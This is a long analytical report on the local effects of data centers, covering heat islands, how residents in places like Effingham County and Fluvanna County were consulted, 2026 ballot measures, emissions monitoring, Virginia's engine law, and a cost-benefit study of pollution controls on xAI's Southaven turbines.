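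Air downwind of data centers was 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer on average, and as much as 4°F (2.2°C) warmer, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Researchers detected the difference up to a third of a mile away.

This is the best evidence so far because it measures the air that people feel. The comparison removes the city's overall warmth, but it doesn't fully separate the servers' heat from the site's, since wind also warms as it crosses a hot roof and parking lot. Driving the same routes around a large warehouse could test this, as could comparing day with night, when the paving cools but the servers keep giving off heat.

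Waste heat is a plausible cause at such short distances. A 36 MW data center running at full power on a ten-hectare site would release 360 watts per square metre day and night, about a third of the power of strong midday sunlight. Its cooling equipment blows out air 14 to 25°F warmer than the surroundings. The evidence comes from four sites in one desert city, so the effect could differ in cooler or windier places.

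### The claim of 2°C

A much more widely reported figure comes from *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), which used satellite data to compare land surface temperatures before and after thousands of data centers opened around the world. It found an average increase of about 2°C, with some warming up to 10 km away, and calculated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

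The study measured surface temperature, which can change far more than air temperature. It left out data centers in dense urban areas to avoid heat from other sources. But it had no comparison group of other new buildings, so its results can't separate server heat from the effect of replacing grass with roofs and asphalt.

Andy Masley, a science writer, showed how large that effect could be. Each satellite pixel covers about 500 by 500 metres. If roofs and paving are 20°C hotter than grass on a sunny day, replacing grass with them across a tenth of the pixel raises its average temperature by 2°C, even if the building is empty.

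Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the study's finding of about 1.5°C of warming out to 1.6 km. A 100 MW data center would supply at most 12.5 watts per square metre over that area even if all its heat went into the ground, and most of the heat rises and blows away. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square metre. The Phoenix result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns air within a few blocks.

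It remains unclear why the satellite data show a sudden temperature jump when the data centers opened. Construction should warm a site gradually, and Masley calls the mismatch "a deep mystery". Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years.

*Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), written for the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body, also attributes the result to roofs and car parks. Judge adds that most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 MW, and predated the AI boom. The institute has a stake in this explanation, but the physics supports it.

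### Separating servers from asphalt

Amenaza Roboto, a group of journalists in Uruguay, tried to separate the two causes at a 12 MW data center in the city of Pando. The group used sharper satellite images to compare the years before construction with those after opening, and adjusted for vegetation and paving. It used a nearby postal depot and textile warehouse as controls. The Pulitzer Center published the results.

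The site's surface warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings, and about 0.2°C of that was a background trend. In the model, 83% of the remaining 1.9°C came from replacing vegetation with buildings and paving, and 17%, or 0.32°C, came from the servers and their cooling.

The split is plausible, but it comes from a model of one site with two controls. The reported odds of a chance result, less than one in a billion, are too low because the 32,861 temperature readings come from the same few plots of land and aren't independent. A difference in roofing material could also account for some of the 0.32°C.

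Generating power on site adds heat. A gas turbine that is 40% efficient burns 250 MW of fuel to produce 100 MW of electricity. It releases the other 150 MW as heat through its exhaust and machinery, and the data center turns the 100 MW of electricity into heat as well. The site therefore gives off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power. Much of the turbine's heat leaves in hot exhaust that rises, and no published study seems to have measured how much of it reaches the neighbors.

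## What say do residents have, and what would community consent require?

Residents near a planned data center in the United States can usually comment on it in some forum before it opens, but they can rarely stop it. The zoning may already allow the building, the state may have exempted its turbines from needing a permit, and local officials may have signed agreements not to discuss the project.

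Campaigners often say that a data center needs the "consent" of the community, but people use the word for at least four things. The table compares them with events in Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion campus called Project Camellia. (It will draw 3.2 GW from the utility Georgia Power, so the dispute is more about how officials made the decision than about turbines.)

| Meaning of consent | What it takes | What happened in Effingham County |
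|---|---|---|
| Being told | Notice early enough to act on | An email to seven people, three business days before the vote |
| Being heard | A hearing before the decision | An open house two days after the vote |
| Bargaining for benefits | Someone to negotiate for residents, and promises a court can enforce | $80 million in promised benefits, outside the signed agreement |
| Being able to refuse | A "no" that binds the developer | No such power |

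### Secrecy before the vote

Georgia Power introduced OpenAI to a coastal Georgia county's development authority in October 2025, according to The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), which is based on public records and interviews. OpenAI insisted that officials sign nondisclosure agreements while it compared several locations, according to AJC's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). In April 2026, the local newspaper reported that the authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, had told a town hall that month that the agency wasn't actively considering a data center.

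The authority approved the deal on July 21 under the code name "Project Gateway". It had posted notice on its building but not on its website, and the next issue of the weekly newspaper that prints legal notices came out the day after the vote. Three people from OpenAI attended the meeting, but no one from the general public did. Herndon says that all the board's meetings are open, as state law requires, and that few people attend them.

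A company has ordinary reasons to keep a site search quiet, since landowners may raise their prices and rivals may learn its plans. Those reasons weaken once the company has chosen a site. OpenAI released Herndon from the agreement only eight days before the vote.

In Ohio, officials in the village of Mount Orab signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer, and state representative Adam Bird responded with a bill to ban elected leaders of villages, townships and counties from signing such agreements, according to Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*. A ban might not have made the Georgia talks public, though. Some Effingham commissioners knew about the talks and hadn't signed an agreement, but they kept silent because they didn't want to scare OpenAI away.

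### Zoning

A zoning code lists what a landowner may build by default and what needs case-by-case approval. Effingham's code allowed data centers by default on industrial land, so the county didn't have to review OpenAI's plan in public before the deal. Earlier decisions had also taken much of the process out of public view. The development authority had made a private company, Broe Real Estate Group, master developer of nearly 2,600 acres and empowered it to sign applications and contracts on the authority's behalf (Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*).

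The planning board in Vineland, New Jersey, voted publicly on the second phase of DataOne's data center, but it had little left to decide. Most members argued that the board should approve the phase because the zoning allowed it, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. One member voted no and asked for a thorough investigation of the environmental effects. Inspectors later found 62 generators without permits at the site.

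Residents have more influence when a developer needs land rezoned, but even a refusal may not stop the project. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital asked to rezone 575 acres of farmland, and the planning commission refused. The company sued two days later, alleging "exclusionary zoning", meaning that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that the township faced a long and costly case. The developer could also have avoided needing the township's approval by partnering with the University of Michigan, which can bypass local zoning. The township settled and allowed the project, which is mostly for OpenAI and Oracle.

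### Air permits and electricity contracts

Regulators have to consider the exhaust when they review an air permit, but only if the company needs to apply for one. Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines, so residents had no application to comment on. In Texas, neighbors of a plant with a standard permit get no individual notice. A comment period can change a project, as it did in Covington, Georgia.

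Electricity contracts get even less public scrutiny. Georgia Power and OpenAI sent a draft of about 100 pages to the state's Public Service Commission six days before the county vote. The terms are secret, and the commission can review the contract but not veto it. Georgians elect the commissioners, and in 2025 they chose two new ones amid anger over power bills. But the commission approved Georgia Power's expansion plans for data centers 11 days before the new members took office.

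### The Georgia lawsuits

Opponents have filed three lawsuits over Project Camellia. In the first, filed on September 2, three residents allege that the county skipped a required public hearing before it changed its zoning to allow data centers without special approval. They want the court to declare that zoning invalid. Their lawyer, Greg Gilluly, told Lee (2026), in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*, that "the people deserve transparency in their government actions."

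The second suit, filed on September 21, accuses the development authority of breaking Georgia's open-government laws and asks a judge to void key parts of the deal (Lee, *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*, 2026). In October the plaintiffs asked for a ruling without a trial (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). A third group of residents sued OpenAI and several officials in November, alleging racketeering and conspiracy (WSB-TV, *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan*, 2026).

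The first two suits have a narrower and more plausible basis than the third, because records can show what notice officials gave and whether they held a hearing. But winning might not change the outcome. If a court throws out a decision because officials skipped a hearing, they can often hold the hearing and make the same decision.

The schedule also favors the developer. On November 17, the county commission approved a preliminary site plan, the second of three reviews, while opponents shouted "shame". OpenAI is already preparing the site and plans to start construction in early 2027, according to Van Brimmer (2026), in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*.

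The protests had some influence on the design of OpenAI's data center, but not on the decision to build it. Commissioners pressed OpenAI to go beyond the county's standards, and the company extended a 20-foot earth bank and a strip of vegetation meant to dampen noise.

Similar cases are under way elsewhere. In Minnesota, one environmental group filed four lawsuits in 2025 alleging that cities had skipped required environmental reviews. In Wisconsin, another group sued utility regulators for withholding how much electricity a Meta campus will use (Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*). In New Mexico, opponents of a campus for OpenAI and Oracle allege that Doña Ana County broke the state's open-meetings law before it approved $165 billion in bonds (Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing*).

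Most of these suits concern procedure. People can challenge the pollution itself by bringing a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, as the NAACP did against xAI, but the Justice Department is trying to establish that the government can end such cases.

### The vote in Fluvanna County

Unlike Effingham, Fluvanna County in rural Virginia held an open debate about a proposed gas plant. The power company Tenaska wants to build the plant next to its existing one. It would supply the grid, and Michael Cork, the biostatistician who modelled the Vantage plant, counts it among the projects tied to AI's growing demand for energy.

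Fluvanna County's planning commission put off a vote on the Tenaska gas plant in October 2025 to gather more information. More than 1,300 people signed a petition against the plant. A Harvard study commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center estimated that the plant's pollution would cause 1.7 to 3.3 premature deaths a year, according to Inside Climate News' *A Gas Plant Proposal for Rural Virginia Gets Local Land Use Approval*. Barry Bibb, who chairs the commission, read research on noise and pollution and said, "I have some major concerns." On February 24, 2026, after about two hours of public comment, the commission voted 5-0 to recommend rejecting the plant (Michon, *Fluvanna Planning Commission recommends denial of Tenaska plant in unanimous vote*).

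The Planning Commission's opposition didn't bind the elected Board of Supervisors. On March 18 the supervisors heard dozens more speakers and approved the plant, with only Chris Fairchild voting against it. Another supervisor, Mike Goad, spoke of "a lot of sleepless nights" and said there were good arguments on both sides, according to Charlottesville Tomorrow's *Fluvanna Board of Supervisors approves Tenaska plant despite Planning Commission's opposition* (2026). The project still needed state approvals.

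One of the main arguments for the plant was tax revenue, estimated at $247 million over its lifetime (Charlottesville Tomorrow's *Tenaska files appeal after Fluvanna Planning Commission votes down gas plant proposal*). If each death is valued at $10 million and the plant runs for 30 years, the estimated deaths would cost $510 million to $990 million. This comparison leaves out the value of the electricity the plant would produce. But the county would collect the tax, while many of the deaths would probably occur outside the county.

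Fluvanna's residents had notice, hearings and a health study, but the decision still went against most of those who spoke. The process could still have been fair, since elected officials are supposed to weigh more than the views of people who attend a meeting. But the outcome shows that a right to be heard doesn't give residents the power to refuse.

### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters had more direct power on November 3, when they decided local measures to restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). By either count, voters sided against data centers on all but one measure.

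Ballot measures on data centers differed a lot in legal force. In Ohio, which had 21 measures, voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while voters in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory, so officials there can ignore the results.

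Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, which goes further than a public hearing but stops short of a ban. According to Ballotpedia, the rule would apply to an $8 billion, 800 MW data center that the city council has been considering for the site of a former General Motors plant. The requirement is about as close as any US city has come to requiring consent in the strict sense.

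The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital is building a large data center. A measure there would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved another large development. Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105 (Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026)). News reports often describe this as a vote for data centers, but the measure wouldn't have banned anything or affected the existing project. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the result was simply a verdict on data centers. The measure's backers blame a campaign against it (Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026)).

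These results are strong evidence that data centers are unpopular in places that have voted on them. They are weaker evidence of concern about air pollution, because voters were also angry about electricity bills, water and noise. They also don't show how the average American town would vote, since people tend to organize ballot measures where opposition is already strong. And a ban on new data centers doesn't reduce the exhaust from existing generators or from those in the next town.

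### What campaigners and lawmakers propose

The NAACP published guiding principles for data centers in September 2025, after nearly 70 campaigners, union representatives, researchers and others met in Memphis (NAACP (2025)). One principle is that no community "should be forced to sacrifice clean air, clean water, or safe homes". Others call for legally binding commitments and for communities to have "clear authority to halt harmful operations". In January 2026 the NAACP added recommendations, including "meaningful community engagement and consent before siting or expanding data centers" (NAACP (2026)). These principles and recommendations don't bind companies or governments unless they agree to them.

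A community benefits agreement can be binding. It is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or protections to a local coalition. NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template* offers model wording:

- Before permitting, and at least every five years afterwards, the developer pays for an independent study of the project's combined effect with other sources on air quality, health, water and electricity costs.
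- A board with a majority of local residents and workers oversees the project and controls a benefit fund. The developer "shall have no voting role".
- The developer pays for independent audits at least once a year.
- The coalition can enforce the agreement through arbitration or in court, and can still sue over physical harm.

The template leaves the sums of money blank and gives residents less power than the principles call for. The board can raise a concern and start a dispute, but it can't shut anything down itself. The developer chooses the auditor after consulting the board, which is a rather weak safeguard.

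The bigger difficulty is getting a developer to sign an agreement. A company that already has its zoning, permits and power contract gains little from one, so residents have the most bargaining power while they can still delay or refuse the project. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for the community, since a coalition may represent its members well but not neighbors who would prefer lower taxes.

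OpenAI's offer in Effingham has some of the same elements. The company promises $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, an annual public audit by an independent firm, and a "Georgia Community Compact" setting out its commitments (OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026)). It first offered $20 million and raised the figure shortly before the vote, according to The Current. Under the terms announced so far, neither residents nor a board they elect would control the money. The company's commitments won't be binding unless the compact gives someone the right to enforce them.

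The NAACP also wants air, water and construction permits to include health assessments (NAACP (2026)). Cork argues that officials now approve data centers without any clear accounting of the harm to public health. Such studies are mostly done when opponents or local officials ask for them. Cork's analysis of the 41 turbines planned for xAI's permanent plant in Southaven projected tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year, and Mississippi issued the permit anyway. If studies were mandatory, officials would receive one in every case, and it would be more credible if neither side had picked the analyst. Officials would still have to decide how many deaths are too many.

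A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to write rules. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reported that at least 11 states were considering one in spring 2026, and called a nationwide moratorium "far-fetched". Maine's legislature passed a moratorium lasting until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

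| Proposal | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAACP principles and template | Binding promises, resident oversight | Voluntary |
| Health assessments in permits | Estimate the harm before approval | An NAACP demand |
| Maine's LD 307 | Pause construction until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| More than a dozen Georgia bills | Regulate or pause data centers | Stalled in the spring |
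| Ohio bill on secrecy | Ban confidentiality agreements by local leaders | Introduced |
| Effingham zoning change | Public review of future data centers | Due for a vote on December 3 |
| Effingham moratorium | Pause future data centers | Postponed until January |

Neither Effingham measure would stop OpenAI. Senator Raphael Warnock has called for a moratorium across Georgia that officials could lift for a project once it has safeguards on utility bills, transparency and pollution (Sen. Raphael Warnock's office, *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*). In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). At the federal level, EPA has instead proposed dropping the minimum for public participation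 in minor-source permits.

### Which community should consent?

All these proposals depend on identifying the community, which is hard at Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines run, but most of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues attribute to them are in other states, many far from the site.

A vote limited to Southaven residents would leave out most of the people at risk. It would also give the decision to those with the most to gain, because their city and county collect the taxes. If everyone affected had to agree, voters would include people hundreds of miles away whose individual risk is tiny. The NAACP's template defines the community as residents, workers and organizations in the project's "impact area", but leaves the parties to decide where that area ends.

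One option is to treat nearby and distant harms differently. NO2, soot and noise are worst close to the site, so it makes sense to give notice, hearings and bargaining rights to everyone within a set distance, including people across a state line. At Southaven, that would include the Tennessee residents who make up most of the people in the NO2 hotspot. A local vote is poorly suited to fine particles that form far downwind. Emission limits better protect the people who breathe them, provided the limits apply even when the host town supports the project.

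### The case against a local veto

Supporters of the project in Effingham County can point to the expected tax revenue. OpenAI expects to be the county's largest taxpayer, and the development authority estimates that it will pay about $870 million over 15 years. That averages $58 million a year, or roughly $770 per resident. The current top taxpayer paid $7 million in property tax in 2025. Officials say the new revenue could let the county eliminate property taxes on owner-occupied homes. Commissioner Roger Burdette told protesters that many constituents support the project.

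Burdette has a point, since people who are content rarely go to meetings. A write-in candidate backed by opponents got almost 1,000 votes in November, in a county of about 75,000 people. But write-in campaigns nearly always struggle, so the result doesn't measure support for the data center the way a referendum would have.

The jobs are a weaker argument. OpenAI promises thousands of construction and permanent jobs, but the signed agreement commits it to 80 in each of five phases, or 400 in total, which is one job for every $50 million invested. However, if a data center is refused, something else may be built on the site. OpenAI's land is in an industrial park, and the company says a warehouse there would bring more traffic and use more water.

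National security is harder for a county to weigh. The Pentagon told a court that it relies on xAI's Grok model, and OpenAI argues that building in the United States strengthens domestic industry. If computing capacity matters to the whole country, one town shouldn't be able to block it. That is a reason to build enough data centers somewhere, but it doesn't show that a particular site is necessary or that its turbines should run without pollution controls.

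A local right to refuse may also push projects towards places less able to use it. In South Carolina, developers tried to build in a mostly white rural community, where residents organized and sued. After that attempt failed, the developers proposed a complex in majority-Black Colleton County, according to Truthout's *Amid the Winter Storm, a Rural SC County Quietly Approved a $2.4B*. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but developers have an obvious incentive to go where they expect less resistance. Other coastal Georgia communities passed moratoria after the OpenAI announcement, which makes places without one more attractive to the next developer.

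This is a good argument for statewide or national minimum standards, but a less convincing one against letting communities refuse, because the residents of Colleton County would hardly be better off if the first community had also been unable to refuse.

The objection about national infrastructure is that if every town can reject projects, most will, even when the country would gain. The November votes suggest this fear is reasonable. A state could address it by keeping the final decision on whether a project goes ahead, while guaranteeing neighbors early notice, an independent health study and the right to insist on the best available pollution controls. Developers would have less to fear from a vote, and residents would have something to bargain with. Residents still couldn't refuse the project, so it would be misleading to call the result consent.

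## How can emissions be monitored and cut, and at what cost?

Neighbors who win a limit on a plant's emissions still need a way to check that the operator complies. The cheapest methods record how long the engines ran but don't measure their emissions.

### Ways of monitoring

| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Rough cost | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and run-time logs | Hours of operation, fuel burned | Faulty pollution controls | Little beyond a meter | Permits that cap hours or fuel |
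| Stack tests | Pollutants in the exhaust for a few hours | The rest of the year | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars per machine | Many permits; federal turbine standards |
| Continuous monitors in the exhaust | Usually NOx, hour by hour | Pollutants with no monitor, such as formaldehyde | Often $100,000 or more per stack, plus upkeep | Most large grid power plants; xAI's permanent plant |
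| Sensors at the fence or nearby | Air close to the site | Which source the pollution came from | $250,000 for a Memphis network | Usually nobody |
| Regulatory monitors | Accurate levels at one spot | Plumes that pass elsewhere | $411,000 grant for a Memphis station | EPA requires states to run them, but not beside data centers |
| Satellites | NO2 over an area several kilometres wide | Small sources, nights, ground-level air | Free data, expert analysis | Nobody |

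(The Memphis figures are project budgets. The other costs are only orders of magnitude.)

Logs and stack tests work best together, because multiplying a machine's operating hours by its emission rate gives its emissions in tons. Qiang and colleagues estimated the Southaven fleet's emissions this way. Such estimates can be wrong if a machine's emission rate changes between tests. If an SCR system that removes 90% of the NOx stops working, NOx emissions rise tenfold, but the hour meter readings don't reveal the failure.

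A continuous monitor would catch that failure within hours. Southaven's temporary turbines don't have one, but Mississippi's July 2026 order requires performance tests of the 14 units with SCR, along with regular temperature and pressure readings.

Continuous monitors make sense for turbines that run day and night, but much less for diesel engines that run 20 hours a year. A site with fifty of these engines would pay a lot for very little data. Neighbors would learn more for the money from a log of every start time, an occasional stack test and a few nearby sensors.

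Satellites can independently check an operator's emissions figures, but only at large sites. Under the conditions of spring 2026, a source near Southaven would have had to emit about 150 kg of NOx an hour to have an 80% chance of being detected. Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emit that much when they generate about 330 MW, while those with SCR would have to generate nearly 4 GW.

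The method is also slow. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, but the team calculates that the increase became detectable only once the data included May 2026. Until March, the fleet emitted an estimated 19 to 120 kg an hour, which was mostly too little to detect.

### Reporting to the public

Public reporting works well for large power plants on the grid, which send EPA their hourly emissions. Data center generators have no equivalent reporting system, and most recent attempts to create one come from Virginia.

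House Bill 154, introduced in the Virginia General Assembly (2026), would have made data centers post on a public website, within 24 hours, the times when their emergency generators had run or were going to run. The bill failed, according to VPAP's *Data centers; use of emergency generation unit, disclosure requirements* (2026). It would have covered only engines that run solely for emergencies, maintenance and testing, so it might have missed the nearly 2,000 generators in Virginia with permits for wider use.

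House Bill 507, as first introduced in the Virginia General Assembly, would have required monitoring devices with monthly public reports, as well as notice to neighbors. Lawmakers had removed the notification rules by February, News From The States reports, and the bill that passed covers only how clean new engines must be. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club still wants the state to warn the public when generators run, according to Hausman.

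Another proposal in the Virginia General Assembly, House Bill 1502, would have the state spend a year working out what all standby generators at permitted commercial sites emit, not just those at data centers. The results would give researchers a baseline but not a continuing record.

A 2026 budget item from the Virginia General Assembly provides for a tax on data centers' electricity use and requires operators to report the power they generate themselves to the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) every quarter. Multiplying those figures by an emission rate would give a rough estimate of pollution from sites with their own turbines. Neighbors couldn't use a quarterly total to check whether the turbines ran on the night of an asthma attack.

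When Washington State's rules require a health impact assessment for diesel exhaust and NO2, the state's Department of Ecology must review it before a developer can build or expand a data center.

Han and colleagues suggest that technology companies add air pollutants and their health effects to the energy reports they already publish. This should be fairly cheap, because companies already collect most of the data, including each site's location, electricity use and fuel use. But the reporting would be voluntary, and annual reports are a poor substitute for hourly data.

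States can also leave a source out of their own emissions projections. In January 2026, a Mississippi state commission approved a draft plan for keeping ozone down in DeSoto County. The plan projects emissions through 2036 but omits the Southaven turbines. Officials who rely on such a plan could overestimate the county's room for new pollution.

### Virginia's law on new engines

The Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026) covers new data center engines. DEQ can't issue a permit for an application submitted on or after July 1, 2026, unless each generator's emission limit is at least as strict as what a "Tier 4 equivalent" machine achieves. Such a machine has SCR for NOx, an oxidation catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot, or equivalent equipment. The law gives no limit in grams, so DEQ has to work out what these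 machines achieve. It may also set stricter limits.

The previous standard allowed 6 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour, according to the consultancy ALL4 (2026). That is about 8 grams per kilowatt-hour, twelve times the federal Tier 4 limit of 0.67.

The law leaves out a lot:

- Generators with permits from before July 1 don't need an automatic retrofit. ALL4 considers it uncertain what happens if an operator later modifies them.
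- The cutoff is the date of the application, so a developer who applied in June can install older-style engines later.
- It applies only to data centers. Virginia DEQ kept its existing standard for diesel generators elsewhere.
- It may not cover gas turbines. The definition refers to an engine and a generator mounted together, without mentioning diesel, but the required controls are those of a diesel engine.

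DEQ was already making the same change through guidance. It began the revision on December 29, 2025, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* (2026), and the new version took effect on April 9 with the same controls and July deadline as the law. The law still matters because a later administration could rewrite the guidance without the legislature's approval.

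Developers responded by applying early, filing 19 applications in the spring under the old standard, nearly two-thirds of them in the last two weeks of June, according to *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* from Oil & Gas Watch, a news site run by the Environmental Integrity Project. Together, the applicants, including Amazon, Google and Vantage, want to install 2.8 GW of generators that could emit up to 671 tons of NOx, 374 tons of carbon monoxide and about 40 tons of soot a year.

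Google applied on June 30 for one building and 21 generators at a site in Chesterfield County that could eventually have four buildings. Generators for the other three will have to meet the new standard. AVAIO Digital applied for 280 generators in Appomattox County on April 9, the day after the governor signed the law.

Oil & Gas Watch estimates that the new standard would have cut NOx from the 19 projects by more than half and carbon monoxide by 90%. The NOx cut is smaller than expected from the twelvefold difference in limits, probably because some of the engines will have SCR anyway. For example, AVAIO's application allows 96 tons of NOx a year from 840 MW, which engines at the Tier 2 limit would emit in about 16 hours.

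Mary Finley-Brook, a University of Richmond professor who leads a coalition against data centers, told Oil & Gas Watch that the timing shows the companies "do not intend to be good neighbors". Applying before a deadline is legal, and some developers may have ordered engines before they knew the rules would change. But a grace period of nearly three months made the rush predictable. Lawmakers could have prevented much of it by basing the standard on the installation date.

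Oil & Gas Watch points out that the new engines may also run more, since Virginia lets generators with these controls run outside emergencies. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Department of Environmental Quality* (2025) limits emergency generators to 50 hours of non-emergency use a year, which can include use during planned outages.

Tax policy could help cut emissions from existing data centers. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on equipment if they invest enough and create enough jobs. A 2026 bill, HB 897, would have also required them to phase out polluting diesel backup generators to qualify, according to Prince William County (2026). Operators replace their servers every few years, so the exemption gives the state some influence over sites that already have air permits.

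### Batteries instead of diesel

Batteries larger than those most data centers now use could power a site through a whole outage. The original version of House Bill 507 would have required at least two hours of battery storage as the primary backup from July 2027, but lawmakers dropped this requirement too. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council wants regulators to require batteries for short outages.

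The example site, with fifty 2.5 MW diesels, emits 12 tons of NOx a year in tests and 3 tons in one three-hour outage. With two hours of storage, the engines would run for one hour of the outage instead of three and emit 1 ton. The annual total would fall only from 15 tons to 13, because the operator would still test every engine.

Batteries do more to reduce emissions in the worst hours. They would cover an outage shorter than two hours with no engine exhaust. In a longer outage, all the engines would still start at once when the batteries ran out, unless the operator used the extra time to start them in stages or move computing work elsewhere.

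Supplying 125 MW for two hours would take 250 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost about $63 million at an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour. Five hours of storage, enough for nearly all the outages that Virginia's operators reported, would cost about $156 million. The site would still need another source of power for an outage lasting days. Damian Pitt of Virginia Commonwealth University recommends moving to Tier 4 engines first and then considering batteries. That order seems sensible because cleaner engines reduce pollution from both tests and outages.

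In Han and colleagues' estimate for 2023, backup generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths attributed to data centers, so most of those deaths would remain even if every data center gave up diesel. The researchers conclude that cleaner electricity would probably do more for public health than cleaner backup fuel.

### The options at Southaven

Qiang and colleagues modelled several ways to reduce deaths from the turbines that power Colossus 2:

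| Change | Reduction in modelled deaths | New equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fit SCR to every turbine without it | 88% | SCR |
| Bring every turbine down to the permanent plant's NOx limit | 91% | SCR |
| Run the cleanest turbines first | 20% to 34% | None |

Running the cleanest turbines first would cut emissions because xAI hasn't been using them fully. The 14 turbines with SCR ran for about 71% of the hours in June 2026. If they ran all the time, xAI could switch off some of the dirtier ones and still generate the same amount of electricity. Emissions would fall by 20% if each running turbine worked at 60% of its capacity, 28% at 80%, and 34% at full power. The lower figures are more realistic because turbines running at full power have no spare capacity.

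The state's timetable ends permission for all the turbines with SCR on December 31, 2026, but lets many without it stay into 2027. The turbines still allowed in January 2027 will emit about 16% more NOx per megawatt-hour, on average, than those allowed in December. The order limits how long each turbine stays and bars new ones, but it doesn't cap the site's total emissions.

A grid connection would remove the exhaust from the neighborhood, but SCR would do more for public health overall in this region, where some of the grid's power comes from coal. In the study's main model, turbines with SCR would do 40% to 49% as much damage per megawatt-hour as the grid, not counting the ammonia they release.

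### Is SCR worth the money?

Qiang and colleagues assessed whether the benefits of fitting SCR to 29 Southaven turbines when they were new would have outweighed the costs. They chose turbines without SCR that ran in June 2026 and were still in use that September. The turbines have a combined capacity of 891 MW.

Buying the equipment would cost $96.7 million, and running it would cost $5.28 million a year. It would remove about 916 metric tons of NOx a year and avoid $23.8 million of health damage, at $11.3 million per death. (All amounts are in 2019 dollars.)

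Most of the costs come at the start and most of the benefits come later, so the team discounts future amounts at 7% a year:

ratio = (yearly benefit × D × A) / (purchase cost + yearly cost × A)

A converts a yearly amount into a single sum today. It is 12.41 for 30 years and 0.93 for one year. D is 0.816 and allows for the delay between cleaner air and fewer deaths. The analysis assumes that only 30% of the benefit comes in the year of the reduction, with the rest spread over the next 19 years. For 30 years:

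(23.8 × 0.816 × 12.41) / (96.7 + 5.28 × 12.41) = 241 / 162 = 1.49

| Years counted | Damage counted | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All states | $241 million | $162 million | 1.49 |
| 2 | All states | $35 million | $106 million | 0.33 |
| 1 | All states | $18 million | $102 million | 0.18 |
| 30 | Mississippi only | $44 million | $162 million | 0.27 |
| 1 | Mississippi only | $3 million | $102 million | 0.03 |

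The 30-year ratios rise to 1.62 for all states and 0.29 for Mississippi if the costs exclude taxes and insurance. Property taxes move money from one party to another, so they aren't a cost to society, but EPA's cost data don't separate them from insurance.

Spread over 30 years, the purchase and running costs come to about $13.1 million a year. At the average emission rate for Southaven's turbines without SCR, that is roughly $6 per megawatt-hour, or $7 in 2024 dollars. This would add about 3% to 4% to the International Energy Agency's estimate of the cost of on-site power.

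### How short stays and state borders distort the sum

A one-year evaluation of selective catalytic reduction (SCR) counts the whole $96.7 million in a single year, as if the owner scrapped the equipment when the turbine left. The benefits of SCR take 9 to 10 years to cover its costs, far longer than any temporary turbine stays on site.

The turbines last much longer than a stay at one site. The company that leases them to xAI depreciates them over 25 years and has contracts with other data centers that could run for up to 18 years. South Australia's government bought nine similar turbines in 2017 for an emergency power plant. By 2022 they were working at two other power stations under 25-year leases. Two other turbines, in Roseville, California, started as temporary units in 2021 and were added to the plant's regular license in 2026, on condition that they use SCR.

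Counting only damage within Mississippi has a similar effect, because about 82% of the damage occurs outside the state. In an analysis limited to one year and to Mississippi, SCR returns about 3 cents for every dollar spent.

Retrofitting a turbine with SCR costs 25% more in capital than fitting it when the turbine is new. Over 30 years, a retrofit's benefit-cost ratio is still 1.29 to 1.40, but over the time these turbines have left at Southaven it is less than 0.08. If SCR is judged only over a turbine's time at one site, a turbine that moves every year could fail the test at each site and never get SCR, even though SCR would have been worthwhile over the turbine's whole life.

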